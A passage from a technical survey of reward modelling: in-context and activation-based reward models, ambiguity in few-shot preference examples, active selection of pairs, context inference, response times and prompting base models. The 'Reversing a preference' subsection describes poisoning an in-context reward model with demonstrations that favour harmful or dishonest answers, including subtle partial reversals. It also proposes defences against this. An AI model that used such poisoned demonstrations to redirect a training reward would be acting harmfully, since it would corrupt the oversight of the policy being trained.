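$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Beta}(\mu\tau, (1-\mu)\tau)\ \|\ \text{Beta}(1 + N/\lambda,\ 1)\big) + \text{constant}$$

A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore

$$\tau^* = 2 + \frac{N}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{1 + N/\lambda}{2 + N/\lambda}$$

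For $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used in most of the experiments, this gives the following targets.

| Demonstrations | Best distribution | $\mu^*$ | $\tau^*$ | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(11, 1) | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | 12 | 2.40 |
| 4 | Beta(41, 1) | 41/42 ≈ 0.976 | 42 | 3.71 |
| 16 | Beta(161, 1) | 161/162 ≈ 0.994 | 162 | 5.08 |

After one demonstration, the model should be as confident in the preferred response as someone who had seen ten votes for it and none against. Each further demonstration counts as ten more votes. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss sets no such limit on the confidence a single label can produce.

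These targets depend on the number of demonstrations, not their content. Suppose ICRM can't distinguish between the pairs in a group, each pair has one demonstration, and the label favours the same kind of response in only 70% of them. The same algebra gives Beta(8, 4), whose mean of 0.67 reflects the disagreement, but $\tau^*$ is still 12. At this ideal optimum, the confidence score would only count demonstrations, so a high score wouldn't show that they agreed. A real network only approximates the optimum.

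### What the demonstrations change

Hong and colleagues tested ICRM on RM-Bench with demonstrations from the same subject area as the test pairs. They gave the same demonstrations to two scalar reward models that had not been trained to use them. One was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on the same preference data as ICRM, and the other was GRM.

| Demonstrations | ICRM (4B) | Skywork (8B) | GRM |
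|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 60.5 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
| 4 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.7 |
| 64 | 70.8 | 67.8 | 64.9 |

On RM-Bench, ICRM improved by about ten points, while the scalar models got slightly worse. But with 64 demonstrations, ICRM only matched the Skywork model with no demonstrations (70.2) and a prompted Qwen3-4B (70.3). ICRM's score varied by about a point between runs, so the small gaps between these three scores mean little. RM-Bench has one fixed standard, which the other models already follow fairly well, so ICRM's advantage has to appear in tests where the standard changes.

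Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on some demonstrations from a safety dataset, then counted how often ICRM chose the reversed preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. They wanted the share of reversed verdicts to match the share of reversed labels. On average, ICRM missed this target by 9.9 percentage points with 8 demonstrations and by 7.6 with 64. The prompted Qwen3-4B missed by more at every number of demonstrations.

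A proportional response may be reasonable if 30% of a company's labels conflict with the rest because they come from customers with different tastes. If those labels are mistakes, the company would want them not to affect any verdicts.

ICRM can also balance two aims. In one test, some demonstrations showed a preference for answering harmless requests, and others showed a preference for refusing harmful ones. As the share of harmless-request demonstrations rose, ICRM gradually became more accurate on harmless requests and less accurate on harmful ones. With some mixtures, the Qwen3-4B version was highly accurate on both.

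Most of ICRM's advantage in calibration came from the penalty in its loss. This table shows the average miss on the safety dataset for four models, all trained with demonstrations.

| Training loss | 4 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Beta distribution, no penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Beta distribution, fixed penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Beta distribution, penalty divided by $N$ | 0.24 | 0.10 |

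Using a Beta distribution without the penalty made no clear difference. Shrinking the penalty as the number of demonstrations grows helped with 32 demonstrations but not with four.

### ICRM as a training reward

Hong and colleagues also used ICRM to train a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics with GRPO. To make ICRM reward correctness, they gave it eight demonstrations, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. None of the demonstrations came from the training problems. The table shows the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

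| Reward | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 50.4% |
| Skywork scalar model | 51.4% |
| ICRM, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 50.2% |
| ICRM, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 53.8% |

ICRM may have beaten the program that checks answers because the program gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt at a problem is wrong, whereas ICRM can still score some attempts above others. But ICRM's lead over the scalar model is only 12 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance, and it disappears with the other value of $\lambda$. The result shows that eight examples can turn a general reward model into a usable mathematics reward, but it does not show that ICRM is better than the scalar model.

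The formula for the reward in this experiment also has a weakness. GRPO needs one number per response, so Hong and colleagues multiplied the two scores:

$$R = \text{softplus}(s) \times u$$

ICRM computes an answer's reward by multiplying its utility by a confidence factor, which the paper calls a heuristic. As with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to every utility leaves the training loss unchanged, but here it can reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose answer A has a utility of 2 and a confidence factor of 0.5, and answer B has a utility of 1 and a factor of 1.5. The rewards are 1.0 and 1.5, so B wins. If both utilities were lower by 3, the rewards would be −0.5 and −3.0, and A would win.

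### Storing the examples inside the model

ICRM has to process its demonstrations along with every response, unless the server caches them. Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, process the examples once and store their effect on the network. The method relies on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has three steps:

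1. Run the model on up to 130 labelled examples, record each head's output at the last token of the input, and average the outputs over the examples.
2. Search for the heads whose averages are most useful. The search tries different sets of heads over 600 rounds and favours those that lead to correct judgments.
3. To score a new response, ask the model whether it meets the criteria, replace the chosen heads' outputs with the stored averages, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

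The model's weights don't change, and the examples take up no room in the prompt, but each new preference requires its own averages and search.

The 2025 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* tests two 7-billion-parameter models that accept both text and images. These are their scores on RewardBench, which is text only.

| Method | Labelled examples | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
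|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0 | 72.0 | 57.9 |
| Prompted judge with demonstrations | 8 | 74.6 | 50.7 |
| Majority of three written verdicts | 0 | 71.5 | 57.7 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 130 | 73.6 | – |
| Activation reward model | up to 130 | 77.2 | 68.8 |

The prompt was at a disadvantage because it contained only eight demonstrations. With 12 examples, the activation method scored 76.1 on Qwen2.5-VL, about 1.5 points higher than the prompt with eight. Fine-tuning used the same 130 examples and did worse, which suggests that retraining is a poor use of so few labels. A prompted GPT-4o still scored far higher, at 87.6.

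Chai and colleagues also built PreferenceHack, a test of whether examples can correct a judge's known biases. Each pair has a correct answer and an incorrect one that GPT-4o-mini has made more appealing by lengthening it, formatting it as a list or giving it a positive tone. For each bias, the judge gets 80 examples and is tested on 920 pairs. The table shows how often it chose the correct answer.

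| Judge | Wrong answer is longer | Wrong answer is a list | Wrong answer is more positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, prompted | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 8 demonstrations | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, activation reward model | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |

GPT-4o chose the longer, wrong answer in 96% of the pairs, and the activation method largely corrected the same fault in Qwen2.5-VL. But the wrong answer is longer in every example and every test pair of the first column. A judge could do well there by always picking the shorter answer, so the test can't distinguish a judge that ignores length from one that has learned to prefer shorter answers. The second kind would serve the company's engineers badly.

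The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide. Chai and colleagues also expect it to work best for narrow preferences. A few examples can show what counts as unsafe, but a few mathematics problems cover little of the subject.

### What each change requires

The table lists what each route needs for a new preference separately from the resources its developers have already used. All five routes also depend on the underlying language model's original training.

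| Route | For a new preference | Already spent on learning to judge | Added to each judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain a scalar reward model | New labelled pairs and a training run | Any earlier pairs that still apply | Nothing |
| Edit a judge's prompt | A description or rubric | The judge's general training | Reading the text |
| R3 | A rubric | 4,000 or 14,000 examples | Reading the rubric and writing out reasoning |
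| ICRM | Up to 64 labelled pairs | About 65,000 examples | Reading the pairs |
| Activation reward model | 12 to 130 labelled examples and a search over heads | The judge's general training | Replacing some heads' outputs |

Every method except retraining lets one set of weights serve both support lines. The company can attach one specification to each customer's question and another to each engineer's. With scalar models, it would have to maintain two, or train one on both groups' labels and get a compromise between their preferences.

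### Reversing a preference

A reward that follows new examples can also follow harmful ones. Hong and colleagues gave ICRM demonstrations that marked the more harmful or dishonest response as preferred. ICRM followed this reversed standard on new pairs up to 89% of the time. Scalar reward models can't be redirected in this way.

The danger depends on who can supply the demonstrations. Someone who controls a policy's training could already reverse a scalar reward by putting a minus sign in front of it, so ICRM gives that person little new power. The risk is greater if customers or outside contractors can add examples, because they could change the reward without access to the weights or the training code. Someone could also reverse the reward by accident, for instance by swapping the chosen and rejected columns in a spreadsheet.

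Partial reversals may be harder to notice. Hong and colleagues designed ICRM to respond in proportion to the mixture of labels, so a contractor who reversed a fifth of them might change roughly a fifth of the verdicts, and the rest would still look normal in a quick check. Chai and colleagues report that their method is robust to noisy examples, but a method that tolerates random errors may not withstand a deliberate pattern of them.

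Hong and colleagues recommend restricting access to unsafe demonstrations, monitoring for misuse and keeping safety filters that apply regardless of the demonstrations. The router company's rule that gives zero to any customer answer without the warning would be one such filter. The company could also keep a few dozen pairs of answers whose verdicts should never change, such as a correct answer paired with one that would damage the router, and recheck the verdicts whenever anyone edits the demonstrations.

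## Can a few examples pin down what a user wants?

The same examples can fit several preferences. Suppose the router company supplies three labelled pairs, and in each one the preferred answer is both shorter and more accurate. The company might want brevity or accuracy. If each label matches the labeller's preference 90% of the time, someone who wants brevity is just as likely to produce these three labels as someone who wants accuracy.

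Bayes' rule updates the odds between the two explanations by multiplying in one ratio for each label:

$$\frac{P(\text{accuracy} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{brevity} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{accuracy})}{P(\text{brevity})} \prod_i \frac{P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{accuracy})}{P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{brevity})}$$

Both explanations give each of the three labels a probability of 0.9, so every ratio is 1. If the odds start at 50:50, they stay there, however many pairs of this kind are added. A pair with a short, inaccurate answer and a long, accurate one would change the odds. If the company prefers the long answer, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

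| Labelled pairs | Odds, accuracy to brevity | Probability of "wants accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| Three in which the shorter answer is also more accurate | 1:1 | 50% |
| A thousand of the same kind | 1:1 | 50% |
| One that separates the two, won by the accurate answer | 9:1 | 90% |
| Two that separate them, both won by the accurate answer | 81:1 | 98.8% |
| Two that separate them, with one win each | 1:1 | 50% |

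The company's choice of which pairs to label can therefore matter more than the number it labels. This is true of both trained and prompted rewards, because the ambiguity is in the labels rather than the model.

If the company wants both qualities, each separating pair tests only one trade between them.

When the examples fit more than one criterion, the judge's earlier training determines which one it applies. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models clearly favoured some features over others. For example, they strongly preferred to label text by sentiment rather than punctuation. An instruction often shifted them towards the other feature, but strong biases were hard to overcome, and the same arithmetic shows why. A judge that starts at 99:1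 in favour of brevity still puts only 45% on accuracy after two pairs that distinguish the two, and reaches 88% after a third.

### Qualities that go together in the training data

In real data, good qualities are usually correlated, but not perfectly. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured how this affects a fine-tuned reward model. They took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels from a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two scores across training sets and tested each resulting reward model on new pairs.

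| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in the test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation in the test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar pairs fell by less than two points, so an ordinary test would barely have shown the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback, the public dataset they used, is 0.63.

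A second overlap can arise when different users write different kinds of prompts. If only engineers ask about network settings and only customers ask about resets, no pair shows how an engineer would want a reset question answered. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with two groups, one judging helpfulness on ordinary requests and the other judging harmlessness on requests designed to elicit harmful answers. When each group had seen only its own kind of request, three reward models with different designs all scored just under 55% on the other kind.

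More preference pairs of the same kind do little to clarify what a user wants. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, where a simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in one task and always blue in another, so a reward model could learn a colour for each task instead of size. After training on 1,000 pairs per task, an ordinary reward model ranked 95% of picking attempts correctly when the colours matched those in training, but only 60% when the colours were swapped.

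Hwang and colleagues then attached a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". Their method turns the reason into a vector and splits the representation of each attempt into a part that lies along this vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and penalises any difference in the remainder. Accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 82%, and was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason. Going from 200 to 2,000 pairs per task barely helped the models that lacked this method, while the model trained with it reached 91%. The researchers generated the reasons from the known rule, so they were always correct, whereas people's reasons would be less reliable.

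### Choosing pairs that separate the explanations

Large datasets help partly because they contain separating pairs by chance. If 5% of the company's pairs force a choice between brevity and accuracy, a thousand random pairs will include about fifty of them. A random set of 16 has a 44% chance of including none, so anyone who puts only a handful of examples in a prompt has to choose them deliberately.

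A developer can choose which pairs to have labelled by calculating how much each label should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. In the brevity example, a pair in which the shorter answer is also more accurate provides no information about which quality matters, while a pair in which the shorter answer is less accurate provides 0.53 bits. The two possible labels for that second pair are equally likely beforehand, which is one bit of uncertainty, and labelling errors account for 0.47 bits of it.

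Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this calculation with robots. A person might demonstrate how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it gets to people. Their method sorts features into those it learned well from the demonstrations, those that are still unclear and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its estimates for the second and assumes that the third hardly matters. The most informative comparison is then between two movements that differ in an unclear feature. The robot also names that feature and asks the person to focus on it.

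In simulation, this method beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the choice of questions and the accompanying explanation each helped, and together they helped more. But if the initial sorting wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, the robot will ask little or nothing about it.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties, where the estimated rewards of two responses are almost equal. This seems to conflict with the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments, in which pairs of similarly strong answers taught models less than random pairs did. The Bradley-Terry model suggests how both can be right. If a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, the information that one label provides about the weights is

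$$p(1-p)\,\tilde\phi\,\tilde\phi^\top$$

where $p$ is the probability of the label and $\tilde\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The first factor is largest for a tie, at 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9. The second is large only if the responses differ. A terse answer and a thorough one that the company values about equally make a very informative pair, while two near-copies of the thorough one teach almost nothing.

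Selecting which pairs to label doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested a method for online DPO that selects prompts the policy is uncertain about, then filters response pairs by the gap in their rewards. With the same number of labels, the method struggled to improve on random selection. The candidate responses came from the current policy and were already varied, so random pairs probably covered most of what the policy needed to learn. Selection should matter more when there are only a dozen labels and the company already knows which two explanations it needs to distinguish.

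### Inferring the context, then judging within it

People who label responses often disagree because they imagine different users, such as a hurried customer or an engineer. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, therefore split the judge's task in two. It first infers the context, meaning the user's identity or purpose, and then judges the responses within that context. Write $\Delta$ for the true difference in value between two responses, $c$ for the true context and $\hat c$ for the inferred one, with hats on the judge's estimates. The error then has an upper bound:

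$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term is the error the judge would make with the correct context, and the second is the effect of getting the context wrong. For example, suppose the full answer is worth 2 points more than the short one to an engineer. The judge would estimate this difference as 1.5 points if it were told the user is an engineer. Instead, it assumes the user is a customer and scores the full answer 1 point lower than the short one. Its total error is 3 points, with 0.5 from judging and 2.5 from the wrong context.

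To measure the first kind of error alone, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends entirely on the context. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other the economics of the food industry. Each is better under one of two criteria, so a judge that doesn't see the criterion has no basis for choosing. The context was either a one-sentence criterion or a longer scenario that implied it, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

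| Judge | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| The Mistral model after training on such examples | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, on 100 examples | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The trained model had an advantage here because its training examples came from the same process as the test examples. On a separate dataset where system prompts set the context, the trained model scored 78.7% and the Llama judge scored 68.7%.

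Judges also sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues told them that the aim was to collect bad examples, so poor responses should score higher. Without this instruction, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with users' original preferences on 72% of Chatbot Arena pairs. Full compliance would have lowered agreement to about 28%, but it fell only to 39%. The untrained Mistral reward model still agreed on 65%.

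A further experiment tested whether a few examples can supply the context. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test pairs as five invented users would. It then wrote a profile of each user based on between 2 and 32 of that user's choices, and the trained Mistral model used the profile to predict the other choices.

| Profile given to the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
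| Inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

A profile inferred from two choices provided 40% of the benefit of the true profile, and one inferred from 32 choices provided 85%. The conditions were favourable, though. Each pair contrasted two distinct criteria, so nearly every choice was informative, and the same model simulated the users and inferred their profiles.

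Inferring a context is harder with real conversations. On Chatbot Arena pairs, the trained model scored 77.2% with no context and 78.1% with one that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two responses. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, the score rose to 90.9%, but that context may have given away the answer, so the last figure isn't a fair test of prediction. The small gain from the guessed context suggests that the prompt and responses contain few clues to what the user had in mind.

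### Do choices carry enough information?

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* argues that binary choices alone are not enough to adapt to unfamiliar users in context, even with unlimited data and an expressive model.

The paper assumes a linear reward. Each type of user has a vector of weights $\theta$, and the reward for a response is the sum of its features multiplied by these weights. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Demonstration $l$ has a feature difference $\tilde\phi_l$ and a label $z_l$ of +1 or −1. To make the mathematics tractable, the paper studies a transformer reduced to one layer of linear attention, which predicts the choice on a new pair $q$ with probability

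$$\sigma\Big(\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\tilde\phi_l\Big)^{\!\top} U\,\tilde\phi_q\Big)$$

The model averages the labelled feature differences and multiplies the result by a matrix $U$, which it learned from many earlier users and can't change for a new one. As the number of demonstrations grows, the average approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tilde\phi^\top\theta/2)\,\tilde\phi\big]$$

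To predict every user correctly, $U$ would have to convert $\mu(\theta)$ back into $\theta$ for every possible $\theta$. But $\tanh$ flattens large values, and no single matrix can undo that. The paper proves that, in some populations, the predicted probabilities stay wrong for some users no matter how many labels those users provide.

The proof uses a single feature with differences of ±1, for which $\mu = \tanh(\theta/2)$. The best value of $U$ in the constructed population is about 2.6.

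| True weight $\theta$ | Average $\mu$ | Decoded weight, $2.6\mu$ | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 1.20 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1.98 | 0.881 | 0.879 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 2.51 | 0.982 | 0.925 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 2.60 | 1.000 | 0.931 |

With two features, the model can pick the wrong winner, whereas with one it errs only in its confidence. Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 2, and the answers in each demonstration differ in only one of these features. The decoded weights are 2.51 and 1.98, so the model underestimates how much more accuracy matters. If a new answer is one unit more accurate than its rival but 1.5 units longer, its true advantage is 4 − 3 = 1, and the user will prefer it 73% of the time. The model instead computes an advantage of 2.51 − 2.97 = −0.46 and predicts 39%.

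The theorem is about this decoder, however, and the claim of impossibility goes further. In the table, every weight has its own average, and the formula $\theta = \ln\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}$ recovers it exactly. The same holds with many features, because $\mu(\theta)$ is the gradient of

$$F(\theta) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\cosh(\tilde\phi^\top\theta/2)\big], \qquad \nabla^2F(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{sech}^2(\tilde\phi^\top\theta/2)\,\tilde\phi\tilde\phi^\top\big]$$

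If the feature differences span the whole space, the matrix of second derivatives is positive definite and $F$ is strictly convex. Its gradient therefore never takes the same value at two points, so no two users share the same $\mu$. The binary labels still contain the information that distinguishes users, but the linear decoder fails to extract it. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood would extract it, because the fitted $\theta$ makes the predicted average match the observed average.

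The paper assumes the spanning condition, which fails in the example that opened this section. If a shorter answer is always more accurate by a matching amount, all the feature differences lie on one line. Many combinations of weights then predict the same choices, so no decoder can distinguish them.

### Response times

The paper's remedy is to record how long people take to choose. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up noisily in favour of one option until it reaches a threshold. Strong preferences build up faster and so produce quicker choices. If $d$ is the difference in reward, the average label and the average time are

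$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(d/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

Dividing the first by the second cancels the $\tanh$ and leaves $2d$. This is proportional to the reward difference, so a fixed matrix can decode it.

The experiments compared users drawn from the training population with users of a new type. One test used simulated users and included both the linear model and GPT-2, which has many non-linear layers. A second test used GPT-2 and 42 people's choices between pairs of foods, with 16 demonstrations.

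| Test | Familiar users, labels only | New users, labels only | Familiar users, with times | New users, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear model | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times helped considerably with new users, although accuracy on familiar simulated users fell. GPT-2's drop to 69.4% without response times shows that it hadn't learned a decoder that works for users outside its training population, but not that the labels lacked the information. Training on a wider range of users might narrow the gap, but the paper didn't try this.

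The theory behind the remedy also averages labels and times over many annotators who share the same preferences. With that many annotators, the strength of the preference can be calculated from the vote alone, without response times. If 98.2% choose one response, the Bradley-Terry gap is $\ln(0.982/0.018) = 4$. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) makes the more modest and defensible claim that timing lets a model learn from fewer choices. For chatbot answers, the time would also include reading, so a long answer could make the decision look hard. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses response times to infer the strength of preferences, acknowledges that the relationship between the two is complex.

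All of this assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate what people value from what they notice or choose by default. If a user picks the short answer nine times in ten, the log-odds are 2.2. That could come from a reward gap of 2.2 and full attention, or from a gap of 4.4 and half the attention. More choices of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

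### Predicting individual annotators

Results are less encouraging in experiments with real people than in those with invented profiles. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi et al., 2026) tested how well language models could predict the judgments of 32 professional annotators. In each task, 21 of them compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing one answer or "neutral". The interface recorded their clicks, scrolling and pauses. They then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud. Four language models were given one to eight of a person's past judgments and predicted 60 others by the same person.

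| In the demonstrations | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and interface records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons helped most, in line with Kwon and colleagues' findings on explanations. Interface records made predictions worse, perhaps because a pause or a click has no fixed meaning. The best set-up that worked on both tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which were 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without demonstrations.

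Part of the benefit came from using the annotator's own demonstrations, since replacing them with other people's lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models predicted the exact verdict 36% to 37% of the time, whereas a rule that follows the majority would always be wrong. But averaged over all the set-ups, the predictions weren't significantly better than always guessing the person's most frequent verdict. If an annotator often says "neutral", that guess will often be right without any understanding of their standards.

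Accuracy levelled off after about four examples. He and colleagues drew the examples at random, balancing only the verdicts, so later examples may often have repeated what earlier ones showed. They didn't test examples chosen to distinguish between competing explanations of a person's choices.

Giving reasons also takes time. A judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took about five more. Eight explained judgments on harmlessness took about 49 minutes, enough time for the same person to label about 52 pairs without explanation.

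### Examples, descriptions or questions?

A one-line description can clarify what a user wants when a thousand badly chosen pairs of examples would leave it ambiguous. Examples are still useful for a standard that is hard to describe, such as the right tone for an angry customer, as long as the examples differ in tone and little else.

Attaching a reason to an example combines the two, but the reason may be wrong, because people don't always know why they chose something and may later make the decision sound more reasoned than it was.

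Another option is to let people correct the inference. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), a language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many example choices, then condenses them into about ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, the system shows the user what it has inferred about them, and they can correct it, for example by changing "like" to "indifferent". In two experiments with about 450 people each, on moral dilemmas and films, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of later choices, and users' edits could improve them further. People could reject an accidental pattern as soon as it appeared, without finding a pair of options that disproved it.

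The system can also ask the user directly. An example prompt in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs a model to ask one short question at a time about how the user wants information presented, with options such as brief, moderate or detailed. In the brevity example, asking "Would you accept a longer answer if it were more accurate?" is as informative as a separating pair if the reply is right 90% of the time. Asking "How much detail do you want?" is much less informative, because someone who chooses "brief" may still put accuracy first. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, but that their success varies widely between tasks. The study used GPT-4o to simulate the users.

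A direct question only helps with an ambiguity that someone has noticed. To find others, the router company could ask a language model to write several rules that all fit its labelled examples. The company could then apply each rule to a few hundred real answers and have its staff label the pairs on which the rules disagree.

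## Can examples in the prompt replace the reward altogether?

The router company could also skip the reward and paste a few good answers into the support assistant's own prompt for it to imitate. This requires no scores, rejected answers or training, but someone has to write the good answers.

### From fourteen conversations to three examples

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried this at Anthropic with language models that had no training as assistants. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. With the prompt, the models chose helpful, honest and harmless responses more often in about 200 test comparisons. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.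 The prompt made small models worse at writing code but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) cut the prompt to three examples and some general instructions, 1,011 tokens in total, and called the method URIAL. Language models graded the answers to 1,000 test prompts on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Untrained, with URIAL | Fine-tuned as an assistant |
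|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

To explain why such a short prompt can work so well, Lin and colleagues compared a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with its base model, token by token, on the fine-tuned model's answers. At 77.7% of positions, the base model also ranked the fine-tuned model's token first. The differences were mostly in words of style or caution, such as "However". They concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a manner of answering. But at each position the base model was continuing the fine-tuned model's text, so the comparison understates how much the two would differ if each wrote its own answer.

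Lin and colleagues didn't recommend URIAL for everything, and expected coding, mathematics and interactive agents to still need training.

### Where the examples fall short

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and then a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10.

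| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Answers to follow-up questions were worse partly because each URIAL example contains only one question and answer. Adding a second exchange to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

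The developers' fine-tuned versions were trained on far more data, so Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same kind of examples they put in the prompt. For first answers, the two methods did equally well with Mistral up to about 50 examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from putting 20 or 30 in the prompt. Fine-tuning was better on follow-ups throughout.

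Examples in a prompt are also easy to spoil. Pairing each of six example answers with the next question instead of its own lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13.

A company today would normally start from a model that is already a competent assistant and need examples only for its own preferences. Prompting competes better with training in this case. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) trains a model on up to seven samples of one author's writing, with diminishing returns after about three. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) keeps the samples in the prompt, adds the model's own failed attempts with explanations, and often beats the trained version. However, *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models given examples still struggle to reproduce ordinary people's styles, especially in informal writing.

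### Fitting a reward to one user

The alternative is to learn a reward for each user. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared six ways of doing this with simply showing the policy examples. Most of the six combine something learned from many users with a small part fitted to one user's preference pairs:

- LoRE learns several basic rewards and gives each user a personal mixture of them, $r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$, with weights that add up to one.
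- PReF works like a film recommender. It describes each user and each response by a list of numbers and multiplies the two lists together.
- PAL places users in a shared space of preferences, so that a new user needs only a position in it.
- VPL infers a hidden description of the user from their labelled pairs.
- MPU gives each user a small network of their own.
- P-DPO has no separate reward model and adapts DPO to individual users.

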